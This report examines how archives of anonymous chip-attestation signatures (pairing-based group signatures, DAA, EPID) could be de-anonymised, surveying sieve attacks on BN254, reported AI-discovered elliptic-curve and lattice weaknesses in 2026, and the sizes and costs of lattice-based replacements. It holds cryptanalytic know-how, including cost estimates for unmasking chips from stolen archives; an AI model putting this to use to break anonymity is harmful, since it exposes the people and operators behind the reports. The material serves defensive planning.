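The sieve first collects a huge number of multiplicative relations between "small" elements of the field. Taking logarithms turns these relations into linear equations, which the attacker solves to get the logarithms of the small elements. Finally, the attacker expresses the target in terms of small elements and adds up their logarithms. Points on a curve have no comparable notion of smallness, which is why nobody has published a similar shortcut for ordinary elliptic curves. Designers of pairing-friendly curves defend against the sieve by making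 the field very large (3,039 bits for BN254).

In 2016, Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu found a faster sieve for fields of this kind. Kanno and Wahby (2026), in *Pairing-Friendly Curves*, explain that many cryptographic libraries had adopted a 254-bit Barreto–Naehrig curve for 128-bit security, meaning that an attack should take about 2^128 operations. After the 2016 result, the curve offered no more than 100 bits of security. TPM 2.0 and EPID had used 256-bit curves from the same family, so almost the same finding applied to anonymous attestation.

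An attack now needed about 270 million times fewer operations, but it remained far out of reach. A supercomputer performing 10^18 operations a second would need about 40,000 years for 2^100 operations. The public estimate then barely changed for a decade. In November 2026, *Praxis* (2026), a paper on a form of encryption that uses BN254, still put the fastest known attack at about 2^103 operations. Designers generate the curve by computing the field's prime from a short seed with a fixed polynomial, which makes pairings fast but gives the attack's sieve extra structure to exploit.

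Other pairing-friendly curves proved much less secure. Starting in 2013, mathematicians found much faster algorithms for fields built on the primes 2 and 3, which some early pairing schemes had used. Two record computations then broke pairings that designers had rated at 128 bits of security.

The sieve also weakens the protection DAA and EPID get from requiring a separate logarithm for each chip. Most of the computation goes into collecting the relations and solving the equations, which the attacker does only once for each field. Each further logarithm in that field takes much less computation. If a scheme computes its pseudonyms on the pairing-friendly curve, an attacker who can compute the first logarithm can probably compute the other 99,999. EPID avoids this by keeping its pseudonyms in a separate group without a usable pairing.

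Designers responded to the 2016 result with larger curves. Based on the best published attacks, *Finesse* rates BLS12-381 at 123 bits of security and BN462, a Barreto–Naehrig curve with 462-bit coordinates, at 130.

### The attacks that AI found in late 2026

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The agency explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. It asked operators to list the algorithms in each system and look particularly for those missing from its approved suites, such as pairing-based cryptography and elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521.

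A joint statement by the NSA and two other federal bodies was calmer, saying that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (quoted in Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's recent research results on lattices and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It too urged organisations to speed up the transition, and asked cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections given what AI can now do.

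None of these statements named a broken curve, so cryptographers tried to infer one. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He noticed that the list excludes the two most common 256-bit curves, P-256 and Curve25519, but does not warn against RSA. He took the mention of pairings as another hint, because most pairing-based systems use exponents of about 256 bits. He also reasoned that the attack must run on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would be a serious threat only alongside a leap in quantum hardware, and the agencies had not mentioned such a leap.

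Ryan Hurst was less confident in interpreting the same list. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), he points out that earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3072 bits, so the new list would probably look the same without any attack. He guessed that the NSA expects AI to find surprises and knows how slowly the government replaces its systems. According to int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi similarly argued that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its suite a decade ago.

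Hurst was right that the advisory's wording could not settle the matter, but evidence from elsewhere soon favoured Valsorda. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, wrote that a source he considered reliable but did not name had told him P-256 was broken. He stressed that cryptographers call a scheme broken when it is weaker than they expected, even if nobody can yet attack a working system.

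On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in the underlying mathematics" of some internet cryptography (quoted in Stone, 2026, *AI Elliptic Curve Weakness*). The companies withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. On 7 December, the New York Times reported that the weakness involves elliptic curves. According to Stone's summary, Anthropic found it in October and OpenAI largely replicated it in November. Some of the newspaper's sources said the attack is practical and needs no quantum computer, but one said it seemed to affect only a weaker version of elliptic-curve cryptography.

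The Ethereum Foundation's warning about BN254 is the most direct public evidence on pairings. The foundation said the warning did not affect ordinary Ethereum wallets, which use a different 256-bit curve without a practical pairing. Maldonado (2026) reports in *Buterin duda de la criptografía de validadores de Ethereum* that by 7 December Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin had extended the concern to BLS12-381. Ethereum's validators, the computers that confirm its transactions, sign with that curve. Halvorsen (2026) reports in *Buterin* that he considers the curve "no longer comfortably safe", but Buterin has not published an attack on it.

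### What the unpublished attack might cost

*Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) relays a rumour about a new algorithm that would leave an N-bit curve with only N/3 bits of security, or about 85 bits for a 256-bit curve, instead of the N/2 bits cryptographers had expected. Cook, a mathematical consultant, estimates that the energy for one such attack would cost around $100 million, with estimates from $10 million to $1 billion. This is speculation, but it can be used to test how the archive would fare if an attack were possible but expensive.

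If that cost applied to each logarithm, the two needed to open the whole archive under the 2004 group signature would cost about $200 million, or less than a dollar per report. A large state could pay that to see six years of a rival's chip activity. For a DAA or EPID archive, 100,000 logarithms would cost $10 trillion and a sample of 1,000 would cost $100 billion, so an attacker would have to choose a few chips. These ratios would change if most of the work were a one-off computation for each curve, as with the sieve.

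The rumour does not specify whether N for BLS12-381 would be the length of the exponents or of the coordinates. If it is the length of the exponents, which have only 255 bits, this curve's security also falls to 85 bits. If it is the length of the coordinates, 127 bits remain. Fleet designers cannot tell from the curve's name which applies, and Valsorda warns against reading "381" as the size of the group.

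It also matters whether the attack works on the curve directly or goes through the pairing, because an attack through the pairing would not affect pseudonyms in a separate group like EPID's. Such an attack would explain why the foundation singled out BN254 and cleared ordinary wallets. But the public evidence also fits a general advance against elliptic curves, which could have made BN254 unsafe first because it had only about 100 bits of security to begin with.

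The security blog int08h asks what an attacker needs besides the public key. An attack that required many signatures from one device would be hard to use on an anonymous archive, since the attacker can't tell which signatures came from the same device. It also couldn't compute the opening key in the 2004 scheme, because the opener never signs anything. An attack that works from the public key alone would have neither limitation.

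### Choosing dates for an archive

It is prudent to assume that a well-funded attacker may already be able to link archived reports signed with BN254 or a similar curve, although nobody has publicly demonstrated this.

For BLS12-381 and larger curves, a quantum attack before 2028 looks unlikely based on the companies' own plans. The timing after that is very uncertain, because IonQ's design could work on schedule or errors in large machines could hold the field back into the 2040s. There is no comparable hardware schedule for predicting when AI might find an attack. OpenAI reportedly told its researchers to stop work on breaking cryptography, but Schneier expects this to help for only a few months, until open models catch up.

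The public may also learn of a break long after the first attacker does. According to the New York Times, about two months passed between Anthropic's discovery and the first public warning about a particular curve, and Anthropic had promptly told the government. An intelligence agency would have no reason to tell anyone. Cook mentions speculation that the NSA has known of the new attack for a decade. No public evidence supports this, but an archive holder could not have detected such an attack, because computing a logarithm from a stolen copy leaves no trace on the original.

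A single best guess is a poor basis for planning. A holder that expected a break in 2035 would treat a report that stays sensitive until 2032 as safe, but a break in 2029 would expose it. The chance of a break in any one year may be small, but it accumulates over the years the secret must last. If a government wants to hide a 2029 training run until 2045, a 2 per cent annual chance of a break adds up to about 28 per cent over those 16 years, and a 5 per cent annual chance to about 56 per cent. Both annual figures are invented, and nobody has the data to choose between them.

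## How do lattice-based group signatures work, and what do they cost?

The most developed alternative to pairings is lattice-based cryptography, which also underlies NIST's main post-quantum standards. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and lattice schemes stay secure as long as nobody can find unusually short vectors in them. Shor's algorithm doesn't help find these vectors, and no published quantum algorithm finds them efficiently. Researchers have been building group signatures from lattices since 2010. These do the same job as the 2004 pairing scheme, with an issuer and an opener, but even the compact ones take up a few hundred times as much space.

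### The two lattice problems

*Learning with errors* (LWE) hides the signer. It involves a public table of random numbers A, a secret list of numbers s and a list of small random errors e. Someone publishes A together with

b = A·s + e (mod q),

where "mod q" means that only the remainder after division by q counts. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Traceable Signatures from Lattices*, define the problem as telling such a b apart from purely random numbers. Without the errors, anyone could find s by solving linear equations. The errors ruin that method, because each step of the elimination multiplies and adds them until they swamp the answer.

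*Short integer solution* (SIS) prevents forgery. Given A, the task is to find a list of whole numbers z, not all zero, with

A·z = 0 (mod q) and ‖z‖ ≤ B,

where ‖z‖ is the length of z and B is a fixed limit. Without the limit this is easy. If A is the single row (14, 81, 46) and q is 100, then z = (−5, 2, −2) is a short solution, because −70 + 162 − 92 = 0. In a real scheme, z must satisfy thousands of such equations at once.

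An archive depends on LWE for longer than on SIS, because forgery stops mattering once verifiers retire a key. But the two problems are closely related, and a fast general method for finding short lattice vectors would threaten both.

Practical schemes use structured versions called Module-LWE and Module-SIS, in which the entries of A are polynomials. A polynomial with 128 coefficients replaces a 128 by 128 block of numbers and takes 1/128 of the space. However, this structure gives A an algebraic regularity that an attacker might be able to exploit.

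### A toy encryption

Suppose an opener wants chips to encrypt their identities to it. In this example q is 100, so only the last two digits of each result count. The opener's secret key is s = (37, 52). The opener picks three random rows, multiplies each by s and adds a small error to each product.

| Random row | Row times s | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (14, 63) | 94 | 1 | 95 |
| (81, 25) | 97 | 1 | 98 |
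| (46, 90) | 82 | −2 | 80 |

The public key consists of the rows and the results. Chip number 7 represents its identity as 70, which leaves room for errors. It picks some of the rows at random, say the first two, and adds them modulo 100 to get (95, 88). It also adds their results, 95 and 98, to get 93, and then adds 70 to get 63. The ciphertext is (95, 88) and 63.

The opener multiplies (95, 88) by s, which gives 91. Subtracting 91 from 63 gives −28, or 72 modulo 100. The nearest multiple of ten is 70, so the report came from chip 7. The extra 2 is the sum of the two errors. For its next report, the chip might pick the last two rows and send (27, 15) and 48. The opener then gets 69, which also rounds to 70. Someone without s sees no connection between the two ciphertexts.

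An attacker can break the toy key by guessing. If every error lies between −2 and 2, there are only 25 possible combinations of errors in the first two rows. The attacker solves the equations for each combination and checks the answer against the third row. The real scheme described below has 2,560 unknowns instead of two, so guessing is infeasible and only lattice methods remain. But in both, as in the 2004 pairing scheme, the public key determines the opening key, so an attacker who solves one mathematical problem can open every signature in the archive.

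### Certificate, ciphertext and proof

Most lattice group signatures follow the encrypt-and-prove plan of Bellare and colleagues. In the notation of *A Gentle Introduction to Blind signatures* (2025), the chip has to prove that

Verify(vk, σ, I) = true and ct = Enc(ek, I; r).

Here, I is the chip's identity, σ is the issuer's signature on it, and ct is the same identity encrypted for the opener with randomness r. The verifier knows ct and the two public keys, vk and ek, but not I, σ or r.

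Lyubashevsky, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Shorter Lattice-Based Group Signatures via “Almost Free” Encryption and Other Optimizations*, published a scheme of this kind in 2021. Its issuer picks a random matrix A and a secret matrix R of small numbers, and publishes A, the product B = A·R and a fixed vector u. To enrol the chip with identity m, the issuer computes a short vector v for which

[A | B + m·G]·v = u (mod q).

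The bar means the two matrices are placed side by side, and G is a fixed public matrix. The vector v is the chip's certificate, and R is a trapdoor that makes v easy to find. The security proof shows that anyone who could produce a valid signature for an identity without its certificate could also solve SIS. The full scheme includes another matrix, needed only for this proof, which makes the signature about 15 per cent larger.

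The chip then encrypts m much as in the toy example, except that it encrypts both m and √q·m. It can't make room for errors by multiplying m by ten, because identities may be as large as q, about 2^64. After removing the part that depends on the secret key, the opener has m + ε₁ and √q·m + ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are small errors. Multiplying the first by √q and subtracting the second cancels m and leaves √q·ε₁ − ε₂. The opener can read both errors from this number and so recover m exactly.

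To prove that it has a certificate, the chip goes through these steps, where M stands for the matrix [A | B + m·G]:

1. It picks a random masking vector y and computes w = M·y.
2. It hashes the report together with its commitments, which are locked versions of the hidden values, to obtain a challenge c. This ties the proof to the report.
3. It computes z = y + c·v and puts z in the signature.
4. The verifier checks that z is short and that M·z = w + c·u.

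The last equation holds because M·v = u. The verifier can't check it directly because M contains the secret identity, so the chip commits to m and w and adds a second proof that the committed values satisfy the equation. A further proof shows that m is a valid identity. The commitment to m has the same form as an LWE ciphertext, so Lyubashevsky and colleagues use one object as both. This is the "almost free" encryption in their paper's title, and it guarantees that the certificate and the ciphertext contain the same identity.

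The mask y does not hide v completely. On average, z is shifted slightly in the direction of c·v, so someone with enough signatures could recover the certificate. The chip therefore discards some attempts, using a rule that makes the distribution of z independent of v. With the parameters of the 2021 scheme, it needs about 27 attempts per signature.

### Why the proof is so large

A signature in the 2021 scheme takes 203 KB, most of it for z. SIS is hard only if the vectors have many entries, so the certificate consists of 24,576 numbers. The signature must contain a masked version of each one, because the verifier has to check that the whole vector is short, meaning that its norm is small. The masks must be much larger than the numbers they hide. With the published parameters, each masked number takes up to 48 bits, or roughly 145 KB in total. In the 2004 pairing scheme, the chip masks only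 five secret numbers, at 32 bytes each on a modern curve.

The encrypted identity accounts for about 22 KB. Most of the rest consists of commitments that the proof needs.

Signature size does not depend on the number of chips. The scheme has room for about 2^64 identities, so fleets of 100,000 and ten million chips would produce signatures of the same length.

### How the signatures shrank

Gordon, Katz and Vaikuntanathan published the first lattice-based group signature scheme in 2010. Its signatures grew in proportion to the size of the group, and it offered only a weak form of anonymity. *Lattice-Based Group Signatures with Logarithmic Signature Size*, from 2013, introduced a scheme in which doubling the group added only a fixed amount to the signature's length. These were mainly theoretical advances. According to Lyubashevsky and colleagues, signatures in the early schemes took around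 50 MB.

Two schemes brought group signatures below a megabyte in 2018. *Floppy-Sized Group Signatures from Lattices*, by Boschini, Camenisch and Neven, describes a 910 KB signature for a group of about 34 million members. Del Pino, Lyubashevsky and Seiler reached 580 KB with a scheme whose signature size and running time do not depend on the group's size. The 203 KB scheme of 2021 improved on theirs. Earlier proofs showed only that the signer knew a somewhat longer vector satisfying a looser version of the equation, so designers had to choose larger parameters to compensate. In 2022, Lyubashevsky, Nguyen and Plançon introduced a framework that proves the vector's exact length, and a group signature built with it takes 86.8 KB.

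*Worst-Case Lattice Sampler with Truncated Gadgets and Applications* (Jeudy and Sanders, 2025) reduced this to 75.7 KB by shortening the certificate. The matrix G contains successive powers of a base number, and the paper's method drops the lowest ones. This leaves a small error in the equation, which the certificate's short vector can absorb. Dropping two of five powers cuts the issuer's signature from 6.7 KB to 4.8 KB but lowers its estimated security from 126 bits to 121.

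Another approach produces much shorter signatures but requires more computation from the chip. *BLOOM* (Lyubashevsky and Nguyen) describes a proof that the signer knows the secret for one column of a large public matrix, without revealing which column. The proof yields ring signatures, which are like group signatures without an opener. These signatures are 14 KB for about 4,000 members and 16 KB for two million. A group signature built the same way also needs an encrypted identity and a proof about it. The matrix has one column for each member, so a chip in the hypothetical fleet would have to process 100,000 columns for every report. An earlier scheme of this type had 60 KB signatures for about a thousand members, but Lyubashevsky and colleagues considered it too slow for groups approaching a million.

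Further reductions in size may be modest. *Design of Advanced Post-Quantum Signatures* (Jeudy, 2026) charts the size of anonymous credentials, which use a similar certificate and proof but don't need an encrypted identity. The first lattice version, from 2016, took more than 670 MB. The best designs on standard assumptions shrank from 660 KB in 2023 to 79 KB in 2024, 54 KB in 2025 and 47 KB in 2026, a reduction of only 13 per cent in the last year.

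### The 2026 redesign

In *Lattice Group Signatures, Revisited*, Delhom, Fouque and colleagues (2026) abandon the approach of Bellare and colleagues but keep all of its security properties. They observe that hiding elements makes a lattice proof complex, so they try to minimise how many it has to hide.

The scheme by Delhom and colleagues uses delegated lattice bases. A short basis of a lattice is a trapdoor like the issuer's R, and its holder can find short solutions for any target vector. The issuer *delegates* by using its own trapdoor to derive a weaker one, which works only for a lattice assigned to a particular member. In principle, the member can then compute a fresh short vector for each message, whereas a member with a fixed certificate has to keep proving that it knows the same hidden vector. Some earlier schemes also used delegated bases but needed complicated "OR-proofs", which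 show that at least one of several statements is true without revealing which. Delhom and colleagues avoid these proofs and use special features of a recent algorithm for finding short vectors. They describe their scheme as efficient, and it relies only on standard lattice assumptions. If the proof hides less, the signature should also be smaller than in comparable schemes of the usual kind, but the 75.7 KB from 2025 is a safer figure for planning.

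The new scheme is for static groups, in which the issuer creates every member's key during setup. That could suit a factory, which can prepare keys for chips it has not yet built. But an issuer that knows every key can sign as any chip, so an owner accused based on an archived report could claim that the manufacturer forged it.

### Tracing one chip without opening the rest

With an ordinary group signature, an opener looking for one smuggled accelerator has to open every report in the archive and thereby unmasks all the other chips. Traceable signatures avoid this. In the lattice version by Tran and colleagues, each member has its own tracing key x. For every signature, the member hashes a fresh random string to obtain a matrix M, and includes the tag

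t = M·x + e (mod q).

Anyone who has a member's x can compute t − M·x. If only small errors remain, that member made the signature. The tag t looks random to everyone else, as long as LWE is hard. An earlier lattice-based proposal omitted the fresh randomness, so each member's tag was the same in every signature and anyone could link that member's signatures.

For the hypothetical fleet, the opener could give an investigator the tracing keys of 50 smuggled accelerators. The investigator would have to test each key against all 219 million reports, but would learn nothing about the other 99,950 chips. Members can also claim their own signatures, so an owner could prove that a particular report came from its chip. However, a tracing key works on both past and future reports, and nobody can take it back. If the investigator leaked the 50 keys, anyone with a copy of the archive could identify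 those chips' reports from all six years.

### Anonymous attestation from lattices

Lattice versions of EPID use a similar tag, a·s + e, where s is the chip's secret and a changes with every report. An attacker therefore still has to solve a separate problem for each chip. The hard part to design was the proof that the chip made none of the signatures on the revocation list.

In the lattice-based EPID that EL Kassem and colleagues proposed in 2019, the chip disguises each entry on the revocation list and proves in zero knowledge that it did so correctly. Jeudy and Sanders report in *Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation* (2026) that such signatures are about 850 MB and take hundreds of seconds to produce and verify. A 2024 scheme built from hash functions needs 11.8 MB and nearly 90 seconds when the list has 1,000 entries.

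Jeudy and Sanders move most of this work out of the zero-knowledge proof. Each entry on the list contains a₁ and the tag a₁·s₁ + e₁, where s₁ is the expelled chip's secret and e₁ is a small error. Anyone can apply small public multipliers, derived from a hash, to both parts of the entry to get a value u₁ and a number close to u₁·s₁. The signing chip creates a one-time key h for Falcon, a lattice signature that NIST has selected for standardisation, and publishes t = h·s + e, where s is its own secret and e is another small error. It uses the secret half of the Falcon key to find a short x₁ such that x₁·h is close to u₁. The verifier multiplies x₁ by t, which gives a number close to u₁·s, and compares it with the number from the list. If the two are close, s equals s₁ and the signing chip is the expelled one.

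The chip needs a zero-knowledge proof for t and a few other values, but not for the individual entries. The signature is about 118 KB plus 5 KB per entry, or 170 KB with ten entries and 5.3 MB with a thousand. Jeudy and Sanders have not yet implemented the scheme.

They also account for a verifier who tampers with the revocation list, which matters if the verifier is a rival state. Such a verifier could copy the value a from an honest chip's earlier report onto the list with a made-up tag. If the chip answered, it would produce a second value based on the same a with a different error, and comparing the two would probably leak information about s, the key to all of that chip's archived reports. To prevent this, chips refuse to sign when they recognise their own earlier values on a list.

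### What the archive would cost to store

The table below shows the space that signatures alone would take up in the hypothetical archive of 219 million reports. On the BLS12-381 curve, a signature in the 2004 pairing scheme consists of three 48-byte points and six 32-byte numbers, or 336 bytes.

| Scheme | One signature | Whole archive |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 pairing scheme on BLS12-381 | 336 bytes | 74 GB |
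| Jeudy and Sanders, group signature (2025) | 75.7 KB | 17 TB |
| Lyubashevsky and colleagues (2021) | 203 KB | 44 TB |
| Del Pino and colleagues (2018) | 580 KB | 127 TB |
| Jeudy and Sanders, EPID, 10 chips expelled (2026) | 170 KB | 37 TB |
| Jeudy and Sanders, EPID, 1,000 chips expelled (2026) | 5.3 MB | 1,200 TB |
| Hash-based EPID, 1,000 chips expelled (2024) | 11.8 MB | 2,600 TB |
| EL Kassem and colleagues, EPID (2019) | 850 MB | 186,000 TB |

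The 2025 group signature is about 225 times as large as the pairing signature. With daily reports, each chip would send 75.7 KB a day and the whole fleet about 7.6 GB. The 17 TB archive would still fit on one large hard drive, which costs far less than a single accelerator, so storage is no reason to stay with pairings for daily reports. EPID signatures become large only when the revocation list is long, and a list of 1,000 entries would mean that one per cent of the fleet had been expelled.

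Signing once a minute instead of once a day would multiply the 17 TB by 1,440, to about 24,000 TB. A chip could avoid this by logging its activity every minute and signing a single hash of the log at the end of each day.

Larger signatures also make the archive slower to steal, though not by enough to protect it. Copying 17 TB over a one-gigabit connection takes about 37 hours, compared with 10 minutes for 74 GB. A thief who only wants to unmask chips needs to copy only the encrypted identities, not the proofs. In the 2021 scheme, those identities make up about 5 TB of the 44 TB total.

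### Could a chip's security processor produce the proof?

Published measurements on ordinary computers are encouraging. Del Pino and colleagues implemented their 2018 scheme and found that every operation took less than half a second on a standard laptop. Argo, Güneysu and colleagues later implemented the entire 2022 proof framework as part of a credential system, to their knowledge for the first time. Jeudy and Sanders found that an issuer running unoptimised code took 84 milliseconds to create a certificate, so one processor could certify all 100,000 chips in under two and a half hours.

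The small security processor that guards a chip's keys is much slower than a laptop. If it were 100 to 1,000 times slower, which is only a guess, work that takes a laptop half a second would take between 50 seconds and about 8 minutes. Even 8 minutes would be acceptable for one report a day, but it would be far too slow for a verifier who wants a fresh report before each job starts.

Memory may be the harder limit. In the 2021 scheme, the masks alone take nearly 150 KB, and the issuer's public matrix B takes 1.7 MB in its simplest form or 216 KB in a more compact one. A typical TPM has only tens of kilobytes of working memory. The processor could regenerate the masks from a short seed as needed and read the matrix in pieces from outside, but both would take extra time, and much of the work would have to be repeated in each of the 27 or so attempts.

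A designer could also divide the work between the security processor and the server's main processor, as DAA does with the TPM and its host. The server belongs to the chip's owner, so it can be allowed to know which chip is signing. It could encrypt the identity and build most of the proof, while the security processor kept the certificate v secret from the server and computed only w and z. But a compromised server could choose predictable randomness and so reveal the chip's identity. The division would also need its own security proof, because the one for the 2021 scheme treats the signer as a single device.

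## How far can lattice-based anonymity be trusted?

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks structured lattices, which the compact group signatures use to save space. The algorithm is far slower than older attacks at the sizes in use, so it does not endanger an archive today. But it shows that the algebraic structure can help an attacker, and nobody can re-encrypt the copies of a report that have already left the chip. A fleet that starts reporting in 2027 could guard against later improvements to the attack by encrypting identities on an unstructured lattice or splitting each identity between two unrelated schemes.

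### The quantum algorithm of November 2026

Structured schemes multiply polynomials under the rule X^n = −1, where the degree n is a power of two. Multiplying by X moves every coefficient one place along and brings the last one back to the front with its sign reversed. With n = 4, the vector (1, 2, 0, −1) becomes (1, 1, 2, 0). This preserves the vector's length, so anyone who finds one short vector has n of them, a symmetry that unstructured lattices lack.

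The most practical attacks ignore this symmetry, as Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains, and treat a structured lattice as if it were as hard to break as an unstructured one. Anthropic's algorithm exploits it. The company had shared its results two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, leaving out smaller factors, as

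n^(poly(k)·log n).

Here k is the rank, the number of polynomials needed to write down one lattice vector, and poly(k) is a polynomial in k.

For a fixed rank, the work grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. The term n^(log n) alone, with logarithms to base 2, is 2^64 for degree 256 and 2^81 for degree 512. Doubling the degree therefore multiplies the work by about 130,000, whereas under an exponential attack it would square the work, from 2^64 to 2^128.

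The rank makes the algorithm hopeless in practice, because poly(k) multiplies the exponent. If poly(k) were just 16, the 2^64 would become 2^1024. CIRG used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate how many quantum operations it would need against ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of NIST's lattice standards for encryption and signatures. Even 2^1000 would be far too few. For comparison, NIST intended ML-KEM-512 to be about as hard to break as the cipher AES-128, which has 2^128 possible keys.

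Before seeing the paper, the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that structured LWE could "no longer be considered quantumly hard", though he expected the constants to make the attack impractical. Once the paper was out, he added that the computation required also grows exponentially with a polynomial in the rank, and that the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*). CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect a better version of the attack soon, but leaves open whether any improvement will make systems in use easier to break.

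Two earlier claims would have been worse for lattice-based cryptography, but both failed. In April 2024, Yilei Chen announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems, but withdrew the claim within about two weeks because of a bug (Aaronson, *That IACR preprint*, 2024). Daniel Simon made a similar claim in August 2026. Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry refuted it the same month by showing that the algorithm discards information it needs, a flaw that no change to the analysis could fix (*Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems*, 2026).

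### Degree and rank in group signatures

CIRG's estimate covers the NIST standards, but a group signature has its own degree, rank and modulus. The table compares some of these parameters. Its last column shows only the degree's contribution to the running time, before the rank multiplies the exponent.

| What hides the secret | Degree n | Polynomials in the secret | n^(log n) |
|---|---|---|---|
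| ML-KEM-512 | 256 | 2 | 2^64 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 256 | 4 | 2^64 |
| Opener's encryption in the 2021 group signature | 128 | 20 | 2^49 |
| Tag in the 2026 lattice EPID, if it keeps Falcon's degrees | 512 or 1024 | 1 | 2^81 or 2^100 |

The 2021 group signature by Lyubashevsky and colleagues uses polynomials of half the degree used in the NIST standards, but many more of them. If poly(k) were the number of polynomials in the secret, an assumption that favors the attacker much more than CIRG's estimate does, the attack would take 2^128 operations against ML-KEM-512 and 2^980 against the opener's encryption. As published, the algorithm is therefore probably even less useful against this group signature than against the standards.

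No one is likely to remove the rank from the formula entirely, either. An unstructured lattice is a structured one with degree 1 and a very high rank, so an attack that worked equally well at every rank would break all lattice cryptography. Schemes with a low degree and a high rank are closer to unstructured lattices. NIST's standards also keep the degree at 256 and gain security by adding polynomials, whereas the new algorithm's advantage grows with the degree.

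In the lattice EPID of Jeudy and Sanders, by contrast, the secret in a chip's tag is a single polynomial, and standard Falcon keys have degree 512 or 1024. The quantum algorithm gains most when the degree is high and the rank is this low. The attacker would still have to solve one tag for each chip.

The modulus and the errors also differ. ML-KEM works modulo 3,329, while the 2021 group signature works modulo a number near 2^64 with small errors. A larger modulus makes LWE easier to solve for a given number of unknowns, so the group signature uses 2,560 unknowns where ML-KEM-512 uses 512. Ryan warns that modulus, error size and rank all have an outsized effect on whether an attack succeeds. NIST's continued confidence in its own standards therefore doesn't automatically extend to a group signature, so a fleet operator should commission a separate estimate for the exact parameters before any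 chip starts reporting.

### Slightly faster attacks on ordinary computers

Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no better attack on mainstream lattice schemes that runs on ordinary computers. Other researchers have found better attacks, but only on impractically large lattices. CIRG mentions recent attacks that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve.

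Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, derives one of them. The cryptographer Nigel Smart produced the text by prompting ChatGPT and offers it for mathematical review, without claiming a practical attack. For secrets made of zeros and ones, the running time is

2^(O(m·n·r / √log(m·n·r))),

where m is the number of samples and r is the number of binary digits the attack keeps from each coefficient. The result depends on a theorem from the work on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

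The attack gains little because the square root of a logarithm grows so slowly. If the errors lie between −2 and 2, one sample is enough and r is 5. If the hidden constant is 1, the exponent is then 5n divided by √log(5n). Guessing a secret of n zeros and ones takes 2^n attempts, and the attack beats this only once √log(5n) exceeds 5, at a degree of about 6.7 million. Smart considers the real thresholds too astronomical to name a size at which the attack would become worthwhile.

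Unstructured lattices have had a similar setback. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) proves that ordinary computers can solve some versions of unstructured LWE with n unknowns in 2^Θ(n/ln ln n) steps, using about as much memory. These include versions with very small errors and a modulus that grows like a power of n. Because ln ln n is about 2.1 for 2,560 unknowns and still only 2.6 for a million, the saving over exponential time stays close to a constant factor in the exponent at any size a chip could handle. The result is theoretical and concerns very large n, but it means that removing the structure does not guarantee exponential difficulty.

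### HAWK and flaws in the schemes themselves

Four months before the quantum algorithm, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a practical attack on a small version of HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that had survived two rounds of NIST's search for additional standards. HAWK relies on the Lattice Isomorphism Problem, in which the attacker sees a disguised copy of a known lattice and must find the transformation that produced it. The AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. For HAWK-256, the smallest setting, this cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Attacking larger keys is still impractical, but they would have to double in size to regain their intended security.

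The attack does not carry over to group signatures. They hide the signer with LWE, where the attacker knows the lattice and has to remove unknown errors, so finding a symmetry of HAWK's lattice does not help. Anthropic also describes the attack as specific to HAWK. The speed and low cost of the discovery are still relevant to group signatures. The model found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, after experts had examined HAWK for two years. The group signatures of 2025 and 2026 have not been through a comparable public competition.

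A scheme can also be broken even if the mathematical problem it relies on remains hard. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) had AI agents propose and test attacks on published constructions, then checked the results themselves. The attacks broke eight constructions, several of them based on lattices. In one commitment scheme, a commitment that should have been tied to a single hidden value could be opened to any message. With two parameter sets of an encryption scheme, anyone could decrypt a message from a single ciphertext. A voting protocol failed to let coerced voters hide how they had voted. In each case, the flaw was in how the scheme was built on its mathematical assumption, not in the assumption itself.

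Some of the failures occurred because a random distribution was not what the designers had claimed. Lattice group signatures depend heavily on such claims. For example, an error in the rule for discarding proof attempts would leave a trace of the chip's certificate in every stored report. An attacker could find the trace without a quantum computer or a new lattice algorithm. For a scheme only a year or two old, such an error is probably a larger risk than a general break of LWE, and a fleet operator can reduce that risk by paying for a hostile review, including by AI, before deployment.

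### Larger parameters and unstructured lattices

CIRG advises users of the NIST standards to choose the highest security level that each application can support. This advice matters more for an anonymous archive than for most applications, because the archive's operator cannot enlarge the parameters later. In the 2021 group signature, raising the number of polynomials in the opener's encryption from 20 to 40 would add about 20 KB to each ciphertext, or 4.5 TB to the hypothetical archive, and would also lengthen the proof. The change would roughly square the work required by the best known attacks. If someone later halved the exponent of that work, as happened to HAWK, the reports would still have their original level of protection. The issuer's certificates only prevent forgery, so their parameters could stay the same.

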